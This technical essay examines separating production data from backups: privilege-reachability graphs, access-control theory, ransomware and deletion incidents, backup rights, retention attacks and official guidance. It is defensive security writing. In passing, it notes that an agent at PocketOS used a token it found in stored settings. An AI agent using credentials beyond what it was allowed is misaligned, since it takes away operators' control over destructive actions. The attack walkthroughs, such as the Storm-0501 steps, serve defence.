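| A script with one credential deletes too much | One side survives | One side survives |
| A credential holder wants to destroy both sides | Needs an accomplice | Can do it alone |
| A credential holder wrongly thinks both sides are obsolete | The other person may object | Nobody else has to agree |
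| An auditor investigates a deletion | Each person answers for one side | One person answers for both |

This works only if the lone administrator stores the production and backup credentials separately. If they are in the same password manager, a thief who opens it gets both. A second Amazon account for the backups could have saved Code Spaces, even if the same employee had managed both accounts, provided that the intruder could not find the second login.

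Small firms often have too few staff to divide every duty. Accountants then recommend compensating controls, such as audit trails and regular review by a supervisor. These help catch a bookkeeper who alters records, but reviewing a log after the fact cannot save a backup that somebody has permanently erased.

Counting the people involved is harder when programs carry out some of the steps. Sandhu considered a company in which software decides whether to approve a voucher. He wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue the cheque, with a rule that no single programmer could modify all three. Some had argued that one program could do all three steps, as long as its programmer did not run it in production. Sandhu's reasoning also applies to automatic clean-up jobs. A company may run one job that deletes old production volumes and another that deletes expired backups, each with its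 own credential, but an engineer who can edit both jobs can destroy both the production data and the backups. It is also unclear whether two agents count as two independent parties.

### The current wording of AC-5

The US government's standard version of the rule is control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. It requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals it needs to separate, and then to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties".

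NIST's discussion of the control says that it addresses the abuse of authorised privileges and reduces the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". NIST mentions dividing business and support functions among different individuals or roles, and says that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audits. It also warns that violations can span several systems, so organisations should consider all their systems together. This matters for backups because a reviewer who looks only at production, or only at the backup service, may not notice that one administrator can delete data in both.

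The text dates from 2020 and is still current. NIST did not change AC-5 in its August 2025 release, and NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, a page updated in July 2026, lists no later release. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, marks the control for systems where a failure would have a moderate or high impact.

AC-5 lists the backup control, CP-9, as related, but it does not require different people to control production and backups. NIST leaves each organisation to list the duties it will separate. An organisation could separate purchasing from payment, document this properly, and still let one administrator delete the database and every backup. AC-5 also refers to individuals and roles, whereas the neighbouring control on least privilege, AC-6, explicitly covers processes that act on a user's behalf. An organisation that wants AC-5 to protect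 its backups therefore has to list deleting production data and deleting backups as duties to separate, and decide how the rule applies to scripts and service accounts.

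## Finding every path by which one identity reaches both

Most access systems let people use one permission to gain another, and Li and colleagues' check does not account for this. For example, an engineer who isn't allowed to delete backups may still be able to reset the password of someone who is.

To find every path by which one identity can reach both the production system and its backups, an organisation has to trace each identity's full authority, one step at a time. A successful restore does not rule out such a path. Jarmak points out that a recovery procedure can pass its test even though it depends on credentials that a thief could use to destroy the means of recovery.

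### Powers that lead to further rights

Five common powers let an identity gain rights that its own entry in the permission list does not mention:

- **Assuming a role.** Many cloud systems let an identity take on a role for an hour or so and act with its permissions. The identity's entry may show only that it can assume the role.
- **Editing a policy.** Someone who can change permissions can add to their own, and can often remove a rule that blocks them.
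- **Reading a stored credential.** Anyone who can open a file or settings page that contains a token can use the token, as the agent at PocketOS did.
- **Resetting a password.** A help-desk account may have no rights over any data, but it can set a new password for an administrator and then log in as that administrator, unless a second login factor gets in the way.
- **Using a more powerful service.** If an engineer can edit a script, the engineer's commands run with all the rights of the server that runs it.

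Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modelled access through a service in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their "indirect" right lets one program read a file through a second program that has permission to read it.

Companies need these powers for ordinary work. Engineers have to update scripts, and the help desk has to reset passwords. Companies can't ban these powers, so they have to trace what access each one can lead to.

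### The search

The method treats the access system as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows.

1. Make a node for every identity, role, credential and machine, and for two outcomes, "destroy production" and "destroy backups".
2. Draw an arrow from one node to another if whoever controls the first can take control of the second, or bring it about, without another person's agreement.
3. Choose an identity and mark every node that its arrows lead to. Then follow the arrows from those nodes, and continue until a round marks nothing new.
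4. Flag the identity if the marked nodes include both outcomes.
5. Do the same for every other identity, and repeat the whole search whenever someone changes a permission, a machine or a network connection.

Without the condition about agreement in step 2, the search would flag nearly everyone, because a production engineer can always ask the backup administrator to delete something. The graph should have an arrow from the engineer to the administrator only if the engineer can take over the administrator's account. Harrison and colleagues similarly advise leaving out the trusted people who could hand over a right when testing whether it could leak, because otherwise the answer is trivially yes.

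Some powers require two things at once, such as a password and a phone that receives a login code. In these cases, the search marks the target only after it has marked both.

If *R*(*u*) is the set of all nodes that the search marks for identity *u*, the system keeps production and backups separate when, for every *u*,

*R*(*u*) ⊉ {destroy production, destroy backups}.

This test is Li and colleagues' rule for a threshold of two, applied to everything an identity can reach instead of just the permissions it holds. An organisation that encrypts its backups repeats the test with "destroy backup keys" in place of "destroy backups".

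The search is fast because it follows each arrow at most once per identity. With 1,000 identities and 50,000 arrows, it takes at most 50 million steps, which a computer can do in seconds. If no power needs two things at once, it is quicker to run two searches instead of 1,000. One follows the arrows backwards from "destroy backups", the other does the same from "destroy production", and whatever appears in both results is flagged.

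### An example with eight nodes

In this invented company, Ana is a production engineer and Ben is the backup administrator. A build server installs new software and sets up new databases. It holds a backup token so it can add each new database to the backup schedule.

| From | Power | To |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | May assume | Production role |
| Production role | May delete live databases | Destroy production |
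| Production role | May edit the scripts that run on | Build server |
| Build server | Keeps in its settings | Backup token |
| Backup token | Logs in as | Backup role |
| Ben | May assume | Backup role |
| Backup role | May delete copies | Destroy backups |

The permissions allow Ana's role to delete databases and Ben's to delete backups. Nobody holds both rights, so the company passes Li and colleagues' check.

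The search from Ana gives a different answer. The first round marks the production role, the second marks "destroy production" and the build server, the third marks the backup token, the fourth marks the backup role, and the fifth marks "destroy backups". Ana, or anyone who steals her password, can therefore destroy both production and its backups by adding a few lines to a script that the build server will run. Ben reaches only the backup role and "destroy backups".

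Only one arrow, from the production role to the build server, joins the two sides. The better way to remove it is to take the token off the build server and have a nightly job on Ben's side look for new databases. The company could instead forbid Ana to edit the scripts, but editing them is part of her job. With the token gone, Ana could reach only the production role, the build server and "destroy production". The new job needs some access to production, but if it can only read the list of databases, it has no path to destroying them.

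### Why no algorithm works for every system

Harrison and colleagues asked whether one algorithm could answer this kind of question for every possible access system, and proved that none can.

A system can be represented as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command may check that certain rights are present and then add or remove rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A table is unsafe for a given right if some sequence of commands could put that right in a cell that did not have it.

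The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. It uses a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
2. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
3. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command that swaps the old rights for new ones. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.
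4. One particular right stands for the machine's final state, so that right appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. An algorithm that could always tell whether a right might leak would also solve that problem, so it cannot exist. Harrison and colleagues add that there is even a single set of commands for which no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table.

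This does not prevent an organisation from checking its own system. Harrison and colleagues say that it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe, and they give cases where an algorithm exists. If no command can create anything, the number of possible tables is finite and a computer can in principle check them all, though this may take too long to be practical. They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about these one-change systems, but the main result stands. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in 1976 whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the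 system's size.

The graph search avoids the difficulty by using a fixed list of nodes and assuming that following an arrow never removes a right. Every round either marks a new node or ends the search, so it must finish. The search ignores new logins, though an intruder can create them, as the one at Code Spaces did. In most systems this misses no paths, because a new login gets only rights that its creator could already obtain.

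With this simplification, the search may flag a path that fails in practice because one step removes a right that a later step needs. A missing arrow is worse, since the search will then report that two sides are separate when they are not.

### A shared directory

The paths that organisations miss often run through a single account, directory, administrator or provider that controls two systems which look separate. For example, the permission lists for production and backups may have no names in common, yet the same directory may hold the accounts on both lists. Whoever controls that directory can log in as any of those accounts.

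Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes how a criminal group used such a path to attack an unnamed large company with several subsidiaries. Each subsidiary ran its own Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on an office network. Synchronisation servers copied the accounts to Entra ID, the directory for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The attackers already had administrator rights over an Active Directory when this part of the attack began.

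1. They took over a synchronisation server and ran AzureHound, a program that maps permissions in Azure and finds paths to higher ones.
2. They tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users, but the company's login rules and second factors stopped them.
3. They moved through the connected office directories to another synchronisation server, which served a different cloud directory, and searched again. This time they found an account that belonged to no person, had the top role of Global Administrator, and had no second factor.
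4. They reset its password in the office directory, and the synchronisation server copied the new password to the cloud.
5. They signed in and registered a second factor of their own. The company also required an approved type of device, so they tried one machine after another until a server met the rule.
6. As Global Administrator, they gave themselves the Owner role over all the company's Azure subscriptions they could find.
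7. They copied the data out and then deleted storage accounts, disk snapshots and backup containers. Locks on some of the storage stopped them at first, but they had enough authority to remove several of those too.

A permission list for the backups would not have included the office administrators, but they could reach the backups through a password reset and a routine copying job, both of which worked as intended. The company could have searched for this path before the attackers found it.

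The sign-in needed a password, a second factor and an approved device. These requirements protected the users in step 2, whose passwords the attackers probably had. They failed in step 5 because the attackers could meet each one another way. A second factor should therefore count as breaking a path only if the identity cannot register or replace it.

Microsoft advises companies to create Global Administrator accounts only in the cloud, with no link to an office directory. This removes the arrow that the attackers used in step 4. *Securing Backup Infrastructure*, a guide from the backup software maker Veeam, recommends that large organisations put the backup server in a separate Active Directory forest, a complete installation with its own administrators.

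A separate directory also makes recovery easier. If the backup administrators log in through the production directory and an attacker destroys it, they may be unable to open intact backups. Owens (2025), in *Protecting Backup and Recovery in the Age of Ransomware*, calls for independent identities for backup systems and emergency credentials that work when the whole production network is down.

### A shared management network

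CloudNordic, a Danish hosting company, lost most of its customers' data in August 2023 after it connected two groups of machines that it had kept apart. LowEndBox's *Danish Cloud Hosting Provider, CloudNordic, Loses All Client Data After Ransomware Attack* (2023) reproduces the company's notice in English.

CloudNordic was moving servers from one data centre to another. By its best estimate, some already carried an infection that nobody had noticed because the attackers had not yet used it. During the move, staff wired servers from separate networks to the internal network used to manage all the company's machines. From there the attackers reached the central administration systems and the backup system. Through the backup system they reached all the storage, the replication backup and the secondary backup. At about four in the morning on Friday 18 August they encrypted everything. The company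 refused to pay the ransom, and most customers lost all the data they kept there.

The second set of backups did not help, because the same system controlled both. Someone created the path by plugging in a cable, perhaps for only a few days, without needing to change anyone's permissions. A search based on last month's network would have missed it.

An intruder who can reach a management system over the network usually still has to log in or exploit a flaw. The notice does not explain how the attackers did this. SecurityWeek reported the same sequence but took it from the same notice, so its report does not explain it either. When drawing the graph, it is safer to assume that an intruder on the management network will eventually get into the management system.

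### A shared provider account

In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted a large part of the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. The deletion involved no mistake by UniSuper and no stolen credential.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the incident to early 2023, when its staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for the fund UniSuper. They left one field blank, and the system filled it with a default that nobody knew about, a one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. A year later, the system deleted the private cloud. UniSuper received no warning because Google sent warnings only for deletions that a customer had requested.

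In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said it had duplicated its systems in two geographies to protect against loss, and the deletion removed both. Google later described them as two zones within one region, which were probably closer together than "geographies" suggests. The distance made no difference because both copies belonged to one subscription and were deleted with it.

UniSuper recovered from backups outside that subscription. According to the joint statement, backups with another provider helped. Google later described backups in its own storage service, in the same region, along with another company's backup software. If both descriptions are right, some of the useful copies were with the provider that had deleted the originals. They survived because the automatic deletion applied only to the private cloud, not to the rest of UniSuper's Google account.

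A different error could have affected more systems. In May 2026 an automated process at Google wrongly suspended the whole production account of Railway, the hosting provider that PocketOS used. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes an outage of about eight hours. Railway had spread its databases across several zones, but all of them belonged to the suspended account. Customers' programs on Railway's own machines and on Amazon's cloud kept running at first, but later became unreachable too, because the system that directed traffic to them depended on a service in the Google account.

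Google restored access to the account within 20 minutes of the first alarm, and Railway reported no loss of data. But if Railway had needed a backup that night, any copy in that account would have been out of reach for an hour or more. The graph should therefore include the provider, with arrows to everything in the account. Customers can't remove the provider's access, so an organisation that wants a copy that provider can't reach has to keep it with a different provider or on its own equipment.

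### The path from backups to production

Most advice on protecting backups concerns an intruder who starts in production. An intruder can usually also get from the backup server into production, because the server has to log in to production systems to copy their data.

Veeam explains that its backup server keeps a database of credentials for the production systems it backs up. The software encrypts the passwords, but the server needs the real ones every night, so anyone with administrator rights on it can decrypt them. A backup administrator can therefore log in to production with a stored password. If that account can delete virtual machines, the administrator can destroy both the production system and its backups.

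CloudNordic's attackers took a similar route when they reached all the company's storage through its backup system. The separate Active Directory forest that Veeam recommends would not block this route, because it keeps production administrators out of the backup server but leaves the production passwords stored there.

An organisation can cut this path by giving the backup server an account that can only read production data. Restoring requires write access, so it needs a second account, which staff can keep elsewhere and enable when they need it. In the graph, the arrow from the backup server then leads to "read production" instead of "destroy production". The server still has to be well protected, because an intruder who can read all the data can steal it.

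### What separation buys

To see how much a shared root matters, suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 2% chance that someone will misuse a given credential to destroy everything it can reach.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of losing production and all backups in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One credential over both | 0.02 | 0.02, or 1 in 50 |
| Two independent credentials | 0.02 × 0.02 | At most 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500 |
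| Two credentials, with a tenth of misuse through a shared root | 0.002 + 0.018 × 0.018 | About 0.0023, or 1 in 430 |
| The same, plus a second backup with its own credential | 0.002 + 0.018 × 0.018 × 0.018 | About 0.0020, or 1 in 500 |

The figure for two independent credentials is an upper limit because the two misuses must also happen close together. If somebody deletes the backups in March and the company makes new ones within days, an October deletion in production does much less harm.

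With a shared root, each credential's 0.02 chance of misuse combines a 0.002 chance that somebody takes over the root, which exposes both credentials, with a 0.018 chance of misuse that affects only that credential. The chance of two separate misuses is 0.000324, so the root accounts for about 86 per cent of the total chance that both credentials are compromised.

Even imperfect separation cuts the risk to about a ninth of what it is with one credential. Adding more copies after that reduces it only slightly. A second backup with its own credential lowers the risk from 0.0023 to 0.0020, whereas halving the chance of a takeover through the root lowers it to about 0.0014. If misuse of either credential has its own one-in-ten chance of spreading to the other side, the risk rises to about 0.0043, because the misuse can start on either side.

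*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2006) makes a comparable calculation for data on two mirrored disks. The data is lost if the second disk fails before anyone has repaired the first. With independent faults and a check for silent errors three times a year, the chance of losing the data within 50 years is 0.8 per cent. If, once one disk has a fault, the other develops one ten times sooner than usual, the chance rises to 7.8 per cent.

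The tenth in their model is not the same as the tenth in the table. Theirs makes a second fault come sooner, while a takeover of a shared root lets someone destroy both sides immediately. Extra copies therefore keep some value in their model. In a simplified version, each new copy multiplies the average time before data loss by

α × (mean time to a fault ÷ mean time to repair),

where α is 1 for independent faults and smaller for linked ones. For the disks in their example, which fail on average after 1.4 million hours and take 20 minutes to repair, this factor is about 4.2 million if faults are independent. At the smallest α they consider reasonable, it is only 10. Fast repair helps against failing disks, but it offers no protection from someone who deletes every copy in one sitting.

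Baker and colleagues call their treatment of linked faults a vast simplification, and the probabilities in the table are invented. Real values would be hard to obtain, partly because organisations have reason to keep quiet about their losses. Baker and colleagues mention rumours that large, professionally run archives had lost data across all their copies through administrators' mistakes, and that the institutions would not discuss it publicly.

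## Dividing the rights to write, read, delete and restore backups

A backup administrator's account usually combines six rights: creating a copy, reading it, restoring it over live data, deleting it, changing how long the system keeps it, and administering the store, which is the storage system that holds the copies. An organisation can divide these rights among several identities, for example like this:

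| Right | Who should hold it | What can go wrong if production holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Create a copy | The nightly backup job | An intruder can add bad copies, which may displace good ones |
| Read a copy | The restore account and the account that tests restores | An intruder can read old data, including records that production no longer holds |
| Restore over live data | A restore account that staff enable when they need it | An intruder or a careless engineer can replace new data with old |
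| Delete a copy | The store's own expiry schedule, and no everyday account | One credential can destroy production and its backups |
| Change retention | A backup administrator | An intruder can shorten the period and let the store delete the copies |
| Administer the store | A backup administrator with no production rights | An intruder can take every other right, or lock the owners out |

Where the software allows it, ANSSI asks for a simpler division, with at least one role for daily tasks and another for strategy and configuration. For online copies at an outside provider, it also suggests separate accounts for writing backups and for reading them.

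Hardly anyone needs the right to delete backups in daily work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepts that an organisation cannot keep backups forever, and its 2024 *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggest that the owner set in advance how long to keep each kind, after which the store can delete expired copies automatically.

When expired backups are deleted on a schedule, the right to change the retention period is almost as dangerous as the right to delete. If a store holds 30 daily copies and someone cuts the period from 30 days to one, the next clean-up removes 29 of them. The NCSC wants the backup service to raise an alert whenever anyone tries to change the retention period for the whole system, even if the attempt fails.

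An organisation that applies Li and colleagues' rule should check that no identity that can delete production can also delete the backups, change their retention or administer the backup store.

### Push and pull

The side that starts the nightly copy must keep a credential for the other. In a push, a program on the production machine sends each copy to the store, so production needs a credential for the store. In a pull, the backup server logs in to production and fetches the data, so it needs a credential for production.

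| Where the intruder is | Production pushes | The backup server pulls |
|---|---|---|
| In production | Finds a credential for the store and can do whatever it allows | Finds no credential for the store |
| In the backup system | Controls the copies but finds no credential for production | Controls the copies and finds a credential for every machine the server copies from |

In both cases an intruder in production can damage data before the next run copies it, so the store needs to keep older versions.

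ANSSI recommends pull backups, in which the backup server opens every connection, and recommends that only backup servers be able to reach the store. An intruder who takes over a web server then has neither a login for the store nor a network route to it. ANSSI also recommends giving the accounts that run backup software as few rights as possible and renewing their credentials regularly, preferably automatically.

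A backup server that pulls data from many machines is a valuable target. TechRadar's *Hackers turn business backup servers into crypto mines*, citing the security firm Huntress, reports that intruders broke into servers running AhsayCBS in October 2026. IT service companies use this program to manage their clients' backups. Two flaws in it became public on 4 October, one that let intruders bypass the login and another that let them run their own programs with full rights on the server. Intruders began using the flaws three days later and had targeted at least five organisations by 8 October. They installed cryptocurrency-mining software, but anyone with full rights on a backup server could presumably also erase its backups. If the server pulled its data from production machines, they could also use its credentials for those machines.

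Whether production pushes its backups or the backup store pulls them matters less once the organisation restricts the credentials. A push credential can be limited to adding copies and a pull credential to reading, though an intruder who steals the pull credential can still read all the live data it covers. A clinic may therefore prefer to push patient records, because production can encrypt them before sending them, and an intruder in the store cannot read them without the key. Pulling suits a public archive well, because someone reading its data would do less harm.

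With a shared drop-off area, neither the production system nor the backup server needs a login to the other. Production exports its data there each night, and the backup server collects the export an hour later. An intruder in production can corrupt that night's export but not the copies the server has already collected, while an intruder in the backup system can read the export but cannot log in to the database.

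Some backup systems install a program on each machine they protect. ANSSI warns that this program runs with high privileges and gives intruders another target. If the machine is virtual, the organisation can instead copy its whole disk from outside, but databases and directories may be hard to restart after a restore.

### Append-only credentials

An append-only credential lets a program add new backups but not change or delete existing ones. The store enforces this by checking each request made with the credential. It must refuse to replace files because, on many storage services, writing a file under an existing name erases the old contents. A program with a right listed simply as "write" may therefore be able to destroy every backup by overwriting each one with an empty file.

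Even a true append-only credential can displace good copies if the store prunes by count. Suppose a store keeps the newest 14 copies, and production adds one each night:

1. An intruder in production steals the append-only credential. The store holds 14 good copies.
2. He uploads 14 worthless files labelled as backups. They can be tiny, so this takes seconds.
3. After each upload, the store's clean-up job deletes the oldest copy to keep the total at 14.
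4. When he has finished, all the good copies are gone, and he deletes the production database.

The intruder never needed the right to delete, because the clean-up job had it.

The NCSC advises keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number of them. If the store in the example kept every copy for 14 days, each good copy would stay for its full 14 days, however many worthless files the intruder added. The intruder would have to spoil every night's backup for two weeks without being noticed before the last good copy expired.

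A time limit works only if the backup store dates the copies by its own clock. Some clean-up programs might accept the dates supplied by the production system and measure each copy's age against the newest copy. One copy dated a year ahead would then make every good copy look a year old, and the next clean-up would delete them all.

Schedules that thin out older copies also need care, because they can delete good copies and keep a bad one. The NCSC gives the example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. If the clean-up job keeps the newest copy from each month, a bad copy added late on 31 October becomes the monthly copy for October. The good daily copies from October then expire during November. The monthly copies from September and earlier are unaffected.

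Time limits give the organisation a chance to notice a problem only if somebody monitors the backups. ANSSI wants backup operators to check for slow networks, changes to the backup policy and data volumes that do not make sense. Fourteen backups in one afternoon would stand out, as would a nightly copy that shrank from 40 gigabytes to 2 megabytes.

The job that removes old backups needs a credential that can delete them. If an administrator stores that credential on the production machine so that one script can make backups and remove old ones, an intruder there can delete the backups, even though the credential for making them is append-only.

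### Restoring as a dangerous act

If an engineer restores Monday night's copy over the live database on Thursday night to recover one missing table, the company can lose three days of orders stored in the other tables.

Someone who can restore backups can do much the same harm as someone who can delete production data. Suppose a backup administrator has no production login. In October he restores January's copy over the live database and then deletes every later copy. The organisation has lost nine months of data, although he used only the backup system. In the graph from the previous section, an identity that can restore over live data needs an arrow to "destroy production". Such an identity should not also be able to delete copies.

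Restoring can also give a person new rights. ANSSI advises against letting users run restores themselves, and gives the example of a malicious user who restores a known copy of `/etc/shadow` onto a server. This file stores hashed passwords on Linux systems. If the user knows the administrator's password from the old file, restoring it makes that password work again. Where users need to restore their own data, ANSSI recommends limiting who may do so and logging every action.

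ANSSI also recommends turning off "cross-restore" by default. This feature lets one backup server restore from another server's store. ANSSI wants especially sensitive systems, such as the directory and the password vault, to have their own backup servers. With cross-restore enabled, someone who runs backups for ordinary office files might also be able to open a copy of the directory.

A restore can also let an intruder back in. If he entered the system in early September and the organisation restores a copy from late September, that copy may contain malicious code he planted. ANSSI advises rebuilding in parts. Staff reinstall applications from files signed by the vendor, check the configuration before restarting anything, and scan the business data for malware before importing it into production.

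### Isolated restores and restore tests

Restoring into an isolated environment avoids most of these dangers, because staff can examine the old data before it touches anything live. It works like this:

1. Staff create empty machines on a network with no connection to production.
2. A restore account copies the chosen backup onto them. It can read the store and write to the new machines, but it has no rights over production.
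3. Staff scan the data, start the applications and compare the results with what they expect, such as the number of orders on the day of the backup.
4. Someone with production rights then copies over the missing records, or moves users to the rebuilt system.

In the example of the missing table, the engineer could copy that one table back and leave three days of orders alone.

Article 12 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms that restore backups using their own systems to keep those systems "physically and logically segregated from the source ICT system" (Springlex, 2022). The act does not define the source system, which could mean the production system or the system that holds the backups. Asked which it meant, EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, answered in *DORA038* that firms should restore on systems that they fully control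 and that have no direct connection to the main system.

Staff can also use the isolated environment to test restores without needing broad rights. The test account only needs permission to read backups and write to the test machines. It cannot overwrite production or delete a backup, so a mistake during a test does little damage. The NCSC similarly wants cloud backup services to let customers test a restore whenever they like without damaging their existing systems.

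The test account is still sensitive because it can read everything in the backups it tests. A test copy of a hospital's database contains real patients' records, so the hospital has to protect the test machines as carefully as production and erase them afterwards.

Tests must also be large enough to be informative. According to guidance from the University of Pennsylvania, occasionally restoring a file or folder for a user does not prove that recovery works. A proper test rebuilds important data, applications and software on a new server and checks whether this takes longer than the business can accept. It should also use only the credentials that staff would have in a disaster. If the tester has to borrow a production administrator's login, recovery depends on that login and could fail without it in a real disaster.

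### What official guidance requires

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) sets out most precisely which accounts may change or delete backups. Its Essential Eight is a set of eight security measures, one of which is regular backups. ASD defines four maturity levels, from Zero to Three, and sets requirements for Levels One to Three. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* lists the requirements, which become stricter in steps:

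- At Level One, ordinary user accounts cannot modify or delete backups, or read backups that belong to other accounts.
- At Level Two, the same limits apply to privileged accounts, except those of backup administrators.
- At Level Three, even backup administrators cannot modify or delete a backup during its retention period, and nobody else can read backups at all, including their own.

Level One of ASD's regularly updated *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) does not separate production from backups. An organisation can meet it even if a production administrator's privileged account can delete both the production data and the backups. Yet the model describes attackers at this level as people who will exploit any special privileges they find and may destroy backups. Level Two removes ordinary production administrators' right to delete backups, but its backup rules do not forbid a backup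 administrator's account from also holding production rights. Level Three reduces that danger by preventing every account from deleting backups during their retention period.

ASD is now replacing this model. In October 2026 it released ASD Essentials, which has separate chapters for office systems, industrial systems and the cloud. According to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, the new framework drops the single maturity rating and specifies outcomes, leaving organisations to choose the controls. The Essential Eight remains available for now, and ASD will assess government agencies against both next year. In June, an ASD official expected to start phasing out the old model in about 12 months and retire it in about 24, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. ASD tells organisations that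 meet Level Three to check whether they also meet the new framework.

The NCSC goes further than ASD on deletion in one of several options it suggests for cloud services. Under this option, the service refuses destructive requests from every customer account, including those of administrators and backup programs. In exceptional cases, the customer can authorise a deletion through a separate channel agreed beforehand. An intruder who controlled all the customer's accounts would still have to compromise that channel.

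The NCSC also considers an intruder who leaves the backups intact but deletes or disables every account that can open them. It therefore advises against any access policy that leaves a single account in control, and recommends a second means of access that works even when all the company's own systems are down. Giving one carefully guarded account sole control of the backups would separate them from production, but an intruder who took over that account could lock everyone else out.

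ANSSI wants backup administrators to have accounts used only for backup work, each belonging to an identifiable person.

| Guidance | Status | Who may change or delete backups | Restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | Recommendations | Administrators with named accounts used only for backups | Users should not restore directly; regular tests |
| Essential Eight, Level One | Australian framework, due for replacement | Any privileged account | Tests as part of disaster exercises |
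| Essential Eight, Level Two | As above | Backup administrator accounts only | As above |
| Essential Eight, Level Three | As above | No account, during the retention period | As above |
| NCSC | Suggestions for cloud services | No customer account, under the strictest option | Tests that leave existing systems unharmed |
| DORA, Article 12(3) | Law for EU financial firms | Does not specify accounts | Segregated systems; the article also requires periodic tests |

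None of these rules requires different people to run production and the backups. One employee with separate accounts for the two jobs could satisfy ANSSI and Level Two. The NCSC's separate channel involves a second party, the backup provider, but only for deletions.

### Slower recovery and small teams

Dividing the rights can delay recovery in an emergency. If a production engineer discovers at three in the morning that a table is missing, and only the backup administrator can restore it, the company has to wait until it reaches that person. A firm with two technical staff may not have a separate backup administrator.

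The objection is sound for small losses, but the organisation can reduce the delay by letting production engineers restore into the isolated environment at any time. This overwrites nothing, and the engineers can then copy back what they need with their ordinary rights. They would need permission to read the backups, so this arrangement suits data that they can already see in production.

In a large attack, shared accounts are more likely to cause the delay. In *Hardening Backups Against Ransomware*, Owens (2022) writes that many organisations he advised realised an attack would destroy the passwords and keys to their backups, even if the backups survived. In others, staff logged in to the backup system through the production directory, which they could restore only from that backup system. He found these problems during exercises but says plenty of real victims have had them too. His evidence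 is his experience as a consultant, without figures, but the circular dependency would stop any recovery until someone found another way into the backup system.

Owens recommends a "battle box", an offline collection of everything needed for recovery, such as emergency passwords, encryption keys, network addresses and instructions. A few key administrators keep it on encrypted USB drives and paper. The box makes recovery faster but puts powerful credentials in one place. Emergency accounts that can read and restore but not delete would limit the damage if somebody misused those credentials.

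Owens suggests a recovery test every three or four months. The first restores only the directory and basic network services, and each later test adds the next most important systems. He estimates that most organisations need 18 to 24 months to reach a reliable full recovery. His later framework also requires backup staff who can carry out the whole recovery if the main administrator is away. He says the framework's controls also apply to a small business with one server. A business with only one administrator would have to train someone else or hire outside help.

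A lone administrator can still hold separate credentials, which protects against a thief or faulty script that gets only one of them. A workable arrangement might look like this:

- The production server has an append-only credential for a store in a separate account.
- The store deletes old copies after a fixed time, so the administrator rarely needs the right to delete.
- The administrator opens the store's management account from a second device, perhaps once a month, and never from the laptop used for production.
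- A sealed envelope with the emergency login is in a safe that one other person can open.

Most of the extra work comes at the start. The second device matters because malware on one laptop could capture both logins, even if the administrator stored them separately.

Separate credentials still leave the firm exposed to the administrator's mistakes and malice, and to an extortionist who threatens him into deleting both the production data and the backups. A firm this small would need a retention lock that even he cannot remove, or an outside party who must agree before anyone deletes a backup.

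## Deletion delays, retention locks and second approvals

A storage system can delay a deletion, refuse it until a set date, or hold it until a second person approves. These controls limit what can be destroyed with a valid backup administrator's credential, but they don't restrain an administrator who can turn them off.

### Soft delete

For a backup, soft delete works like this:

1. An administrator asks the store to delete a backup.
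2. The store checks that the administrator has the right to delete it.
3. It removes the backup from the ordinary list and starts the delay.
4. Until the delay ends, staff with the right permission can undo the deletion.
5. The store then erases the backup for good.

The delay works only if somebody undoes the deletion in time. If *D* is the delay, *N* the time it takes to notice the loss and *R* the time it takes to respond, the condition is

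*D* > *N* + *R*.

Suppose a clean-up script deletes a database at 18:00 on Friday and staff notice at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. With a 48-hour delay, such as the one Railway applies to deleted volumes, the storage system would have erased the data at 18:00 on Sunday. A 72-hour delay would leave staff nine hours to respond. But if Monday is a public holiday and staff return at 09:00 on Tuesday, 87 hours have passed and even the 72-hour delay has expired. A one-week delay would cover both cases.

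People usually take longer to notice missing backups than missing production data, because a deleted backup causes no trouble until someone needs it. An intruder can therefore delete the backups, wait for the deletion delay to run out and then destroy production. An automatic alert shortens the time to notice, provided that someone reads alerts at weekends too. The security company Elastic publishes a rule for this purpose, *AWS Backup Vault Deleted or Vault Lock Removed*, and describes both events as rare and high-impact.

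Intruders often go unnoticed for longer than a week. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median time between an intruder's entry and discovery, known as dwell time, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage cases, and intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days.

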